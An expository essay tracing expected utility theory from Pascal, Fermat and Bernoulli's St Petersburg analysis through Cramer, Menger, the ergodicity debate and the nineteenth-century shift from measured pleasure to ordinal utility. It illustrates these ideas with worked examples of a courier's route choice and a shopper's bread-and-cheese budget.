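# Utility and the rational agent: how an economic idea came to define what an intelligent agent optimises

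## What it means to choose by utility

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the standard of whoever is choosing. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An agent is anything that chooses, usually a person but also a firm or a computer program. Mathematicians who studied gambling worked out the idea in the eighteenth century. Economists later made it their standard account of choice when outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers took it up as a theory of practical rationality, and researchers in artificial intelligence used it to define what a rational machine would do.

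A courier has 45 minutes to deliver a parcel and can take one of two routes. The first always takes 30 minutes. The second goes over a railway crossing and takes 20 minutes if the crossing is open or 60 if it is closed. The crossing is open with probability 0.8.

An obvious way to compare the routes is by expected value, found by multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results. For the crossing route that gives 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes, two minutes shorter than the certain route. Over a year of deliveries, a courier who always takes the crossing will spend less time on the road but miss the deadline on one delivery in five.

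Suppose the courier cares about this, and gives a 20-minute delivery a utility of 1, a 30-minute delivery 0.9 and a 60-minute delivery, which comes too late, 0. The expected utility of an option is the same kind of sum as before, with utilities in place of minutes:

EU(option) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, and u the function that gives each outcome its utility.

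| | Crossing open (0.8) | Crossing closed (0.2) | Expected time | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain route | 30 min, utility 0.9 | 30 min, utility 0.9 | 30 min | 0.9 |
| Crossing route | 20 min, utility 1 | 60 min, utility 0 | 28 min | 0.8 |

The certain route now has the higher expected utility. The two calculations disagree because expected time weights every minute equally, whereas this courier's utility falls by only 0.1 between 20 and 30 minutes and by 0.9 between 30 and 60, a range that includes the deadline. A courier who disliked every minute equally would give 30 minutes a utility of 0.75, since it is three quarters of the way from 60 to 20, and would prefer the crossing, whose expected utility is 0.8. Minimising expected time is therefore a special case of maximising expected utility, in which utility falls in a straight line as the minutes pass. With these odds,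 the decision depends on whether the courier's utility for 30 minutes is above or below 0.8.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a description of everything the agent cares about in the result of a choice. "60 minutes" is a complete description if the courier cares only about arrival time. If the courier also minds getting wet, then 60 minutes in the rain and 60 minutes in the dry are different outcomes and need separate utilities. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a rule from another philosopher, James M. Joyce, that a description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some circumstance present to the same outcome without it. Few real decisions would fully satisfy this rule. Joyce accepts that people work with less detailed versions of their problems, and thinks this is rational so far as they have reason to believe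 that the full version would give the same answer.

A lottery, in the technical sense, is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The crossing route is a lottery that gives 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2. The certain route is a trivial lottery that gives 30 minutes with probability 1. Treating both as lotteries lets the agent rank them against each other.

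The preference relation records that ranking by listing which options the agent ranks at least as high as which others. The agent strictly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B but not the other way round, and is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as high as the other. Decision theorists usually require a preference relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C.

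The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for numbers to represent the ranking, with higher numbers for preferred options. If an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's, which is impossible. If an agent has no view on how A compares with B, any two numbers will misrepresent it, because unequal numbers imply a preference and equal numbers imply indifference.

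Both conditions can be disputed. If a preference is simply a disposition to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, because the courier at the junction will go one way or the other. But if a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, the agent may not have made one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts, for example, that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers therefore require only that an agent's missing preferences could be filled in without contradiction.

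Transitivity is open to doubt because people may focus on different features in different comparisons. A buyer might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks, and end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome replies that a fully described car does not become better or worse because of what it is compared with. If the comparison does change something the buyer cares about, the description of the outcome should include that change.

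Thoma points out a problem with that reply. If "A when the alternative is B" may always count as a different outcome from "A when the alternative is C", then any circular preferences can be redescribed as transitive, and transitivity no longer forbids anything. Broome's own remedy is to count two outcomes as different only where it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. This seems right to many, but it means that the formal conditions depend on some prior view about what it is reasonable to care about.

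### How much the numbers mean

If every route had a fixed travel time, the courier would need utilities only to rank the routes. Routes of 20, 30 and 60 minutes could have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, or 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and −40. This kind of utility is called ordinal, because any numbers in the same order work equally well.

When outcomes are uncertain, preserving the order of the utilities is not always enough to preserve the choice. Multiplying each of the courier's utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 14 and 5. The certain route then has an expected utility of 14 and the crossing route 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13, so the courier still chooses the certain route. Cubing the original utilities also preserves their order, changing 1, 0.9 and 0 to 1, 0.729 and 0. But the certain route's expected utility is now 0.729, while the crossing route's is still 0.8, so the courier chooses the crossing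 route instead.

So an agent that averages utilities needs interval-scale utility, in which the ratios of differences carry meaning as well as the order. Under the original numbers, the step from 30 minutes to 20 is one ninth of the step from 60 to 30 (0.1 against 0.9). After multiplying by 10 and adding 5, it is still one ninth (1 against 9). After cubing, it is more than a third (0.271 against 0.729), so the cubed numbers describe a courier with different priorities. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries as expected utility, then so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Economists often call such utility "cardinal".

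Temperature works the same way. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens used Centigrade and Fahrenheit as his example of interval scales. Each has an arbitrary zero and unit, and an equation of the form x′ = ax + b converts one into the other. He added that if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values, it is not even an interval scale. A courier choosing among routes with fixed travel times could cube the utilities and still choose the same route, but the cubed numbers give the wrong answer for the choice between a route with a known travel time and a gamble.

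An interval scale doesn't tell us whether one delivery is twice as good as another, because moving the zero changes the ratio. For the same reason, 20 degrees Centigrade is not twice as hot as 10. Utilities on such a scale also can't be compared between people without further assumptions. Two couriers' choices might both fit the numbers 1, 0.9 and 0, even if one courier would lose the job over a late parcel and the other would get a mild telling-off. Each scale runs from that courier's worst outcome to their best, and the couriers' choices don't determine how the two scales compare.

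The 0.9 comes from a method that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, suggested in 1926. An experimenter offers the courier a choice between a certain 30 minutes and a gamble between 20 minutes and 60, then adjusts the odds until the courier does not mind which. If that happens when the chance of 20 minutes is 0.9, then 30 minutes has a utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 for 60 minutes to 1 for 20 minutes. The method assumes that the courier values a gamble at its expected utility, which a sceptic might well question. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later proved that such a utility function follows from conditions on preferences alone.

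### Where the probabilities come from

The courier's 0.8 could come from published figures or from a hunch. If the railway publishes figures showing that the crossing is closed for exactly a fifth of the day, the courier can treat the probability as known. Economists, following Frank Knight's work of 1921, call this choice under risk. If the courier is new in town and has only a hunch about the trains, there is no known probability, and the courier faces uncertainty in Knight's sense. The courier can still put a number in the formula, but it will be a subjective probability, a measure of the courier's own degree of belief.

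The boundary between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson counts a choice as made under risk whenever the agent finds it suitable to act as if it knew the probabilities. His example is a patient who learns that an operation has succeeded for 99 per cent of a million similar patients. This patient's true chance may be unknowable, but 99 per cent is still a sensible figure to use. Stefánsson also describes a predicament worse than uncertainty, called unawareness, in which the agent cannot even list what might happen. A courier who has never heard of the crossing cannot assign a probability to its being closed. The expected-utility formula requires a list of outcomes, so it cannot directly help this courier.

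### Advice, prediction and design

People use the same formula in several ways, and a fact that counts against it in one use may not matter in another. As a normative theory, it concerns how an agent ought to choose. Given the courier's utilities and probabilities, taking the crossing would be a mistake, no matter how many couriers do it. This does not mean that a rational courier must calculate expected utilities. Thoma distinguishes a standard for judging choices from a procedure for making them, and notes that the theory could be a good standard but a poor procedure. This would be true if most people are bad at calculating expected utilities and do better with rules of thumb, such as "never risk a deadline".

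As a descriptive theory, expected utility theory concerns what people actually do, so evidence can refute it. The historian of economics Ivan Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, imagines a man who agrees that buying a lottery ticket is not sensible for him and buys it anyway. The theory fails to describe his choice, but its advice may still be sound. Seeing one courier take the crossing proves very little, because anyone whose utility for 30 minutes is below 0.8 ought to take it. To refute the description, an observer needs several choices by the same agent that no single set of utilities could produce together.

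An engineer who writes dispatch software uses the formula as a specification, rather than to judge or describe a person. The engineer supplies the utility function by writing down how good each outcome is, and the program searches for the route with the highest expected utility. A specification can't be false in the way a description can, but it can fail to match what the company wants. If the company wants parcels to arrive on time and the engineer tells the program to minimise expected minutes, the program will send every parcel over the crossing, and one in five will arrive late even though the program's arithmetic is correct.

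### Is the utility in the agent?

The 0.9 can be interpreted in two ways. On the first reading, which Thoma calls realist, it refers to something in the courier's mind, such as the strength of a desire, and the courier takes the certain route because it scores higher. On the second, which she calls constructivist, utility is a compact description of the courier's preferences. The courier chooses as if maximising the expectation of a function with those values, whether or not any such quantity exists in the courier's mind. Economists have often preferred this "as-if" reading because they can observe choices but not desires. Moscati also favours it.

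Stefánsson reviews the complaints against the as-if view. One concerns people who seem to differ only in their taste for risk. Suppose two people both insist that each extra pound is worth the same to them, but one is eager to take an even bet to win or lose £100 and the other refuses. The as-if theorist has to represent their different feelings about gambling as a difference in how they value money, because the shape of the utility function is the only thing in the theory that can vary. This may not matter for predicting their bets, but it looks like the wrong explanation of them.

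The as-if reading also makes it hard to give advice. Thoma points out that if an agent's preferences already meet the theory's conditions, telling it to maximise expected utility adds nothing, because that just means acting on those preferences. If they do not meet the conditions, the agent has no utility function to maximise. Constructivists accept this and instead advise agents to have preferences that fit together well enough for a utility function to describe them. A realist can more directly advise the courier to consider how much each outcome matters and choose accordingly. But that helps only if the courier can tell by introspection that 30 minutes is worth 0.9 and not 0.75, and it is far from clear that people can.

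The same ambiguity arises with machines. A dispatch program that stores a table of utilities and multiplies them by probabilities literally has a utility function. A program that follows a fixed list of rules may make the same deliveries without such a table, and its utility function is then only an observer's summary of its behaviour.

The idea of choosing by utility changed meaning more than once before it was applied to machines. From the 1650s, mathematicians equated the fair price of a gamble with the money it would pay on average. A puzzle about a game with infinite expected winnings led Daniel Bernoulli, in 1738, to average the utility of the outcomes instead. Most economists accepted his rule from the 1870s to the 1910s but had largely abandoned it by the early 1940s, as they came to treat utility as only a ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it on a new basis in 1944, and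 in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to choices without known probabilities. From the 1970s, experimental evidence accumulated against it as a description of how people choose. By then decision analysts were using it as a practical tool, and AI researchers, who needed an account of what a machine ought to do, had begun to adopt it.

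## 1654–1738: From expected money to expected utility

The theory of choice under uncertainty grew out of the question of how two gamblers should fairly divide the stakes if they have to abandon a game before either has won. Suppose each has put in 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and one leads by two rounds to one. The Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli, writing in 1494, would have divided the money in proportion to the rounds won, which gives the leader about 43 coins. In 1654 the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat agreed to base the division on what each player could expect to win if play continued, as the physicist Ole Peters recounts in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010). In the next round, the leader would have an even chance of winning all 64 coins and an even chance of ending up tied, in which case a fair share would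 be 32. The leader should therefore get ½ × 64 + ½ × 32 = 48 coins, the expected value of the winnings.

The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens made this a general rule in 1657, in the first published book on the subject. In his example, someone hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and another person picks a hand. Huygens wrote that the game is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5 shillings to the person picking. Most scholars in the field accepted the rule over the next fifty years, according to Moscati. Nicolaus Bernoulli, from a family of Basel mathematicians, was one of them. *Roman Law on the Just Price in Nicolaus Bernoulli's Mathematics* (Kennefick, 2025) describes how Bernoulli's doctoral thesis of 1709 applied the new mathematics to a basic rule of contract law.

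Huygens values the gamble at five shillings whether the player is a beggar or a banker. That makes sense for a judge dividing a pot, who should not favour the richer or the poorer player, but less sense as advice to one person about what to accept.

### A game with an infinite price

In September 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game that the rule could not sensibly price. A player rolls a die until it shows a six. A six on the first throw pays one écu, a French coin. A six on the second throw pays two, on the third four, and so on, doubling each time. The expected payoff is

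1 × 1/6 + 2 × 5/36 + 4 × 25/216 + …

Each term is five thirds of the one before, because the prize doubles while its probability falls by only a sixth. The sum has no limit, so by Huygens's rule a player should pay any price to play. Nicolaus thought this was both bad advice and a bad description of how people behave.

The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer simplified the game in 1728 by replacing the die with a coin. The player wins one ducat if the coin first lands heads on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ if on the nth. The expected payoff is

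1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 4 × ⅛ + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

which is again infinite, although Cramer thought that no reasonable person would pay even 20 ducats. This coin game is the one that people now call the St Petersburg game.

Nicolaus's own solution was that sensible people treat very improbable events as "morally impossible" and give them no weight. The price then depends on their cutoff. Someone who ignores chances below one in a thousand values the coin game at 4.5 ducats, and someone who ignores only chances below one in a million values it at 9.5.

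Cramer kept the probabilities but changed the value of the money. He suggested that a person might get no more pleasure from a larger sum than from 2²⁴ (16,777,216) ducats. The first 24 possible prizes then contribute half a ducat each, or 12 in total. All the later prizes count as 2²⁴ ducats and together contribute ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 ducat, so the game is worth 13 ducats. The calculation is the same if the person running the game cannot pay out more than 2²⁴ ducats. Cramer thought this was an even better way to put it, and it needs no theory of utility. Peters calculates that capping the prizes at about a billion dollars would similarly reduce the expected payoff to about $15.

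Cramer wasn't happy with the ceiling, because 100 million ducats give more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much. He then suggested that satisfaction is proportional to the square root of the sum, so that 40 million gives twice as much as 10 million. The expected satisfaction from the game is then (2 + √2)/2, or about 1.71. A sum of about 2.9 ducats gives the same satisfaction, and Cramer considered this closer than 13 to what ordinary people would pay.

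### Bernoulli's logarithm

Nicolaus also put the problem to his cousin Daniel Bernoulli, a mathematician and physicist then working in St Petersburg. Daniel worked out his answer before he saw Cramer's letter, and the city's Imperial Academy of Sciences published it in Latin in 1738. It reached most economists much later, in English, as Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954).

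Before it reaches the coin game, the paper considers a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket that will pay either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The ticket's expected payoff is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thinks the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. The two men value the ticket differently and neither is mistaken, so its worth to each must depend on something besides the prizes and the odds. Bernoulli concludes that people should average the utility of the prizes instead of the money.

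To do this he needs to know how utility depends on wealth. He assumes that a small gain brings an increase in utility proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the wealth that a person already has. One ducat adds as much utility to a fortune of 100 as ten ducats add to a fortune of 1,000. If x is wealth, y utility and b a constant that sets the unit, then

dy = b · dx/x

Adding up these small increases from a starting wealth of α gives

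y = b · log(x/α)

Every doubling of wealth therefore adds the same amount of utility. Each further ducat adds less than the one before, a property economists later called diminishing marginal utility.

The logarithm of zero is infinitely negative, which would seem to be a problem for anyone with no money. Bernoulli avoids it by counting earning power as wealth. A beggar who makes ten ducats a year will not give up begging for a single payment of 50. If he would accept 100, then his wealth is 100 ducats, and only someone starving to death has zero wealth. Bernoulli also admits exceptions to his assumption. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would.

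Averaging logarithms leads to a convenient rule. If a gamble would leave someone with wealth x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, then it is as good as having for certain

x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

This is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the possible fortunes together instead of adding them. Bernoulli applies it to a man who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 on an even bet. He will end up with 50 or 150, for an average of 100, so by the old rule the bet costs him nothing. By the new rule it leaves him with the equivalent of √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so it costs him about 13. Bernoulli calls this "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether". For a man who owns 200 ducats, the same bet costs just over six.

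Insurance looks like a bad bet by the old rule too, at least for the buyer. Bernoulli's merchant, Caius, has bought goods in Amsterdam that he can sell for 10,000 rubles once they reach Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred go down on the way, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. If Caius has x rubles besides the goods, insuring them leaves him with x + 9,200 for certain. Sailing uninsured is equivalent to

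(x + 10,000)^0.95 × x^0.05

The two are equal when x is about 5,043. Caius should insure only if he has less than that.

An insurer with a fortune of y rubles gains utility by selling the policy if (y + 800)^0.95 × (y − 9,200)^0.05 is greater than y. Setting the two equal gives the merchant's equation with y in place of x + 9,200, so Bernoulli simply adds 9,200 to the merchant's threshold of 5,043 to get 14,243 rubles. Anyone with more than that should be willing to sell the policy. When a merchant below the first threshold deals with an insurer above the second, both gain utility, even though the merchant loses an average of 300 rubles to the insurer. At a premium of 600 rubles, the merchant's threshold rises to 20,478 and the insurer's to 29,878. At a premium below 500 rubles, no insurer should offer the policy, however rich.

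The rule also favours spreading risks. Suppose a man has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, and each ship carrying the goods has a one in ten chance of being lost. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if he sends them in one ship and 7,033 if he splits them between two. Using more ships raises the value further, but never above the expected payoff of 7,200.

Bernoulli turns to the coin game only after this. The game is worth exactly two ducats to someone who has nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, four to someone with 100 and six to someone with 1,000. By the same formula, a person would need nearly 300 billion ducats before it made sense to pay 20 to play.

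Bernoulli wrote that his propositions "harmonize perfectly with experience", but he offered no measurements of anyone's choices. The coin game doesn't single out the logarithm, because Cramer's square root also gives it a modest price, as would other functions that flatten out. Bernoulli himself thought his theory and Cramer's were remarkably close. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons accepted most of Bernoulli's practical conclusions but called his assumptions arbitrary, in a passage that Lengwiler (2008) quotes in *The Origins of Expected Utility Theory*. Nicolaus had already told his cousin in 1732 that the theory was satisfactory for a man evaluating his own prospects, but that a third person judging what was equitable between the players was in a different position.

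### The price of a ticket

One of Bernoulli's rules does not fit the rest of his paper. To find the most that someone should stake on a gamble, he calculates the expected gain in utility from the prizes as if playing were free, then finds the payment that would reduce the buyer's utility by the same amount if nothing came back. In his letter, Cramer balances pain against pleasure in the same way.

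Peters, in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738*, shows the problem with this by asking how much a person should pay for a dollar. With Bernoulli's logarithm, a man who has 100 ducats gains as much utility from receiving 50 as he loses from giving up 33. Under the rule, he should therefore pay no more than 33 ducats for a guaranteed 50. The correct method subtracts the price from every possible outcome before taking logarithms, which lets him pay up to 50. Peters considers Bernoulli's rule an error in the founding paper of modern economics, with consequences for tens of thousands of studies.

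The mistake is real, but its consequences look much smaller than that. In the 50-ducat bet, Bernoulli does subtract the stake, comparing fortunes of 50 and 150. He also subtracts the price in his equation for buying a ticket to the coin game, and notes that a buyer should pay a slightly different amount from what the ticket would be worth to someone who already had it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the correct formula in 1814, and modern textbooks use it too, as Peters (2011) himself reports in *Menger 1934 revisited*.

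### Menger's faster prizes

The logarithm gives the coin game a finite value because the prizes double while their utilities rise only by roughly equal steps. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that someone could design a game with faster-growing prizes. For a player with wealth W, let heads on the nth toss pay

W · e^(2ⁿ) − W

The player then ends up with W · e^(2ⁿ). Heads on the first toss multiplies the player's wealth by about 7, on the second by about 55, on the third by nearly 3,000 and on the fourth by nearly nine million. The gain in logarithmic utility is 2ⁿ, with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each possible toss therefore contributes 1 to the expected gain, and the sum is infinite again.

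The same trick works on any utility function that rises without limit. For each n, some sum of money has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and a game that pays that sum for heads on the nth toss has infinite expected utility. For Cramer's square root, prizes of 4ⁿ ducats are enough. The trick fails only if utility has an upper bound, because expected utility then can't exceed that bound. Cramer's ceiling of 2²⁴ ducats sets such a bound. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) describes a bound on utility, or on the number of tosses, as still the most favoured solution.

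Lengwiler finds the same difficulty in Pascal's argument for religious belief, published in 1670. Pascal held that eternal bliss is infinitely good, so even a tiny probability of God's existence outweighs any finite pleasure a believer gives up. When utilities are infinite, the size of the probability no longer matters. Lengwiler's remedy is to discount the future. This makes the value of even an eternal afterlife finite, so the answer again depends on how probable that afterlife is.

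Peters denies that Menger refuted logarithmic utility. The smallest prize in Menger's game is more than six times the player's fortune, so a player who pays the whole fortune for a ticket cannot lose. Peters therefore considers a version in which heads on the nth toss pays e^(2ⁿ) ducats regardless of the player's fortune, with a smallest prize of about 7.39. He points out that logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. A player with 1,000 ducats would therefore refuse a ticket at a finite price, 1,007.39 ducats, because half the time paying it would leave the player with nothing.

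But the same player would borrow a little and pay 1,007, with an even chance of being left with less than half a ducat. Menger objected that no normal person would do this. Peters agrees that real people would be ill-advised to follow the rule so literally, since on his account it assumes that they can play again as often as they like. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) add that the utility function needn't be bounded if the things it measures already are. This is a reasonable defence of the logarithm for ordinary amounts of money, but it doesn't help a theory meant to rank every conceivable lottery, which is the kind Menger's argument concerns.

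### A logarithm from compound growth

Peters is interested in repeated play because he thinks the logarithm has nothing to do with how people feel about money. The idea goes back to John Kelly, who in 1956 worked out how much a gambler with private information should bet on a horse race to make his money grow as fast as possible. Kelly thought utility was too general to help with the problem.

Suppose a man with 100 ducats repeatedly takes Bernoulli's even bet, staking half of his current wealth each time. Each win multiplies his wealth by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5. These factors average 1, so his expected wealth stays at 100 ducats however long he plays. But if he wins five times and loses five times, in any order, he ends up with 100 × 1.5⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 24 ducats. The expected value stays at 100 only because a few players have long runs of luck. A player who won all ten bets would have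 more than 5,700 ducats.

In general, if outcome i multiplies wealth by rᵢ and has probability pᵢ, then over a long series of bets it happens in a fraction pᵢ of them. The average growth factor per bet approaches

r₁^p₁ × r₂^p₂ × …

and its logarithm is the sum of the pᵢ · log rᵢ. This is Bernoulli's formula for the expected change in utility. For the even bet the growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.5), or 0.87, so the 13 ducats that Bernoulli's gambler loses in utility are also the 13 per cent that a repeated gambler loses per bet in the long run.

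A process is ergodic if the average over time for one case equals the average across many cases at one time. Compounding wealth is not ergodic. Peters argues that the original mistake was to average over what he calls parallel universes, when a real person lives through a single sequence of events. On this view, the logarithm comes from compounding, and the square root has no justification.

Economists have replied that expected utility never relied on averaging over time or over universes. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, note that the theory covers a single choice by a single person. It requires the person to imagine outcomes that will not happen, but so does any decision that involves probabilities. They also give an example in which choosing the higher average growth rate is a bad decision. Someone with $10,000 chooses between two processes,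 each lasting three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round. The second multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by 10^−200,000. The first certainly leaves less than a cent, while the second almost certainly leaves $10 million. Yet the first has the higher average growth rate, because the rare loss in the second is so extreme.

Peters could answer that three rounds are too few for his rule, which assumes a long series. That answer limits where the rule applies, and the example still counts against Bernoulli, because someone with logarithmic utility would also choose the first process, with its certain loss. The example depends on the logarithm having no lower bound, whereas Menger's game depends on it having no upper bound.

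Some experimental evidence supports Peters. Meder and colleagues gave each subject about $150 and had them choose repeatedly between fifty-fifty gambles. In one treatment the gambles added to or subtracted from the subjects' wealth, and in the other they multiplied it. Subjects were more cautious when the gambles multiplied their wealth, as the growth theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that only ten of the 312 choices in each treatment counted towards the payment, so subjects never held the intermediate sums. They add that multiplicative gambles are harder to assess, which could make people cautious for reasons unrelated to growth.

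The sharpest attack is Toda's *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023). Toda, an economist, compares how much of a person's savings should go into shares under the two theories. If shares return four percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20 per cent, the growth rule is to put everything into shares. In a standard version of expected utility, the fraction to put into shares is the growth rule's fraction divided by γ, a measure of the investor's aversion to risk. An investor with γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility, also puts everything into shares, but one with γ = 2 puts in half. Toda admits that this won't impress anyone who already rejects expected utility. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, sides with Peters against the textbook model but says that the model's faults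 were already well known.

Toda's stronger objection is that people do not just let their money grow. They earn wages, spend some of their savings in middle age and live on the rest in retirement. Economists can work out how much such a person should spend and when, once they have a utility function for spending at each age. Toda could find no such answer from the growth theory twelve years after Peters first published it.

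## 1789–1967: How economists turned utility from measured pleasure into a ranking

English economists took the word "utility" from moral philosophy rather than from the study of gambling. The philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, in *The Principle of Utility* (1789), defined it as an object's tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. By this definition, a coat has utility because it keeps someone warm. Bentham wanted lawmakers to judge every policy by whether it added more to the happiness of the people affected than it took away, which required a way to measure happiness.

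Bentham listed four things that determine the size of a pleasure or pain for the person who feels it: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, and how soon it will come. For judging an act, he added three more: "fecundity", the chance that a pleasure will lead to more pleasures; "purity", the chance that it won't lead to pains; and the number of people affected. In a footnote to the chapter, *Value of a Lot of Pleasure or Pain, How to Be Measured*, he called these seven the dimensions of value and included six lines of verse to help readers remember them.

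To judge a law, a legislator would start with one person, add up the values of the pleasures the law would bring them, and subtract the values of the pains. Repeating this for everyone else and adding the results would show whether the law did good or harm overall. Bentham didn't expect anyone to go through the whole procedure before every decision. He also gave no rule for turning intensity, duration and certainty into a single value. Multiplying them, which seems the natural method, requires a unit of intensity.

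Bentham thought people already reasoned this way when they bought land, since they pay more for an estate they will hold for longer, get sooner or are surer of getting. But he admitted that they never consider how intense the resulting pleasures will be, because that depends on what each owner does with the land. His example therefore didn't help with intensity, the hardest dimension to measure.

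### The last unit of money

In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), Jevons quoted Bentham's definition with approval but added that, in economics, the only test of whether something is useful to a person is whether that person wants it. He made maximising pleasure the central problem of the subject and set out to treat it with calculus.

Jevons asked his readers to divide a day's food into ten equal parts. Someone who loses the last part will hardly suffer. Losing a second will make them clearly feel the lack, losing a third will harm them, and further losses will bring them to the edge of starvation. Each part therefore has less utility than the one before it. If u is the total utility of a quantity x of food, a little more food adds utility at the rate du/dx. Jevons called this rate the final degree of utility, and economists now call it marginal utility. It explains why people put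 almost no value on water although they can't live without it. They usually have so much that one more litre adds almost no utility.

Bernoulli had made a similar assumption about money, using a logarithmic utility function. Jevons applied the idea to each good separately, without specifying the shape of each utility curve.

He then considered how someone should divide a stock of barley between two uses, such as bread and beer. If a little more barley would bring more utility as bread than as beer, the owner should move some from beer to bread. As bread becomes more plentiful its marginal utility falls, while that of beer rises, and the owner should stop when the two are equal. When goods have prices, the same reasoning applies to each unit of money. If a pound of silk exchanges for three pounds of cotton, the marginal utility of cotton should be a third that of silk. In general, a person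 has divided their spending in the best way when

MU₁/p₁ = MU₂/p₂ = MU₃/p₃ = …

where MU is the marginal utility of each good and p its price. The last penny then yields the same utility on every good. A German civil servant, Hermann Heinrich Gossen, had published the same condition in 1854, but almost nobody read him.

Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and found a unit of pleasure hard to imagine. He proposed to infer feelings from their effects, as physicists measure gravity by the motion of a pendulum. "The will is our pendulum", he wrote, and the price lists of the markets record its swings. When a shopper stops buying more tea, we can infer that a little more tea and its price in money are worth about the same to them. But the purchase doesn't show that one pleasure is twice another, and Jevons accepted that people can seldom make such a judgement. He also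 saw no way to compare one person's feelings with another's. One mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and if the difference applied equally to everything, nobody would discover it.

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed measuring happiness in units of the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He treated all these units as equal and added them up over time. He imagined an "ideally perfect instrument", which he called a hedonimeter, that would plot the intensity of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The area under the curve would be the quantity of happiness.

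Edgeworth also summed pleasure across people, because he thought any systematic morality required it. One unit of pleasure felt for one unit of time would count the same whoever felt it. He accepted the awkward consequence that the greatest total happiness may require giving more to people who get more pleasure from the same means. The scheme depends on treating all just-noticeable increases in pleasure as equal, a first principle that Edgeworth conceded he could not prove.

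In another part of his book, he pointed out that mathematicians can often locate a maximum without numbers, if they know only that one quantity is greater than another or that a quantity's growth is slowing. He also described a "line of indifference". Someone with some bread and cheese could trade a little of one for a little of the other, at a certain rate, and be no better or worse off. Joining all the combinations that a person finds equally good gives an indifference curve.

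### Different utilities, the same shopping

Edgeworth had derived indifference curves from utility. In *Manual of Political Economy* (1906), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto started instead with the curves, which he thought economists could get directly from experience. He wrote that a person could disappear once they had left economists a photograph of their tastes. Pareto argued that these curves do not determine how much utility anyone gets.

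A shopper with £24 can buy loaves of bread at £2 and wedges of cheese at £3. Let x be the number of loaves and y the number of wedges, and suppose first that the shopper's utility is u = xy. The marginal utility of bread is y and that of cheese is x, so Jevons's condition is

y/2 = x/3

Together with the budget, 2x + 3y = 24, this gives six loaves and four wedges. Now suppose instead that utility is u = log x + log y. The marginal utilities are 1/x and 1/y, and the condition becomes

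1/(2x) = 1/(3y)

which is the same equation rearranged. The shopper again buys six loaves and four wedges.

| Loaves | Wedges | Cost | xy | log x + log y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | £24 | 18 | 2.89 |
| 6 | 4 | £24 | 24 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 2 | £24 | 18 | 2.89 |

The utility functions xy and log x + log y lead to the same choices at every price and budget, because the second is the logarithm of the first, and taking logarithms keeps numbers in the same order. Hicks and Allen pointed out in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I* (1934) that nothing in a person's behaviour would favour one such set of numbers over another. *About John Hicks*, a page on his work, credits the pair with the terms "ordinal" and "cardinal" utility.

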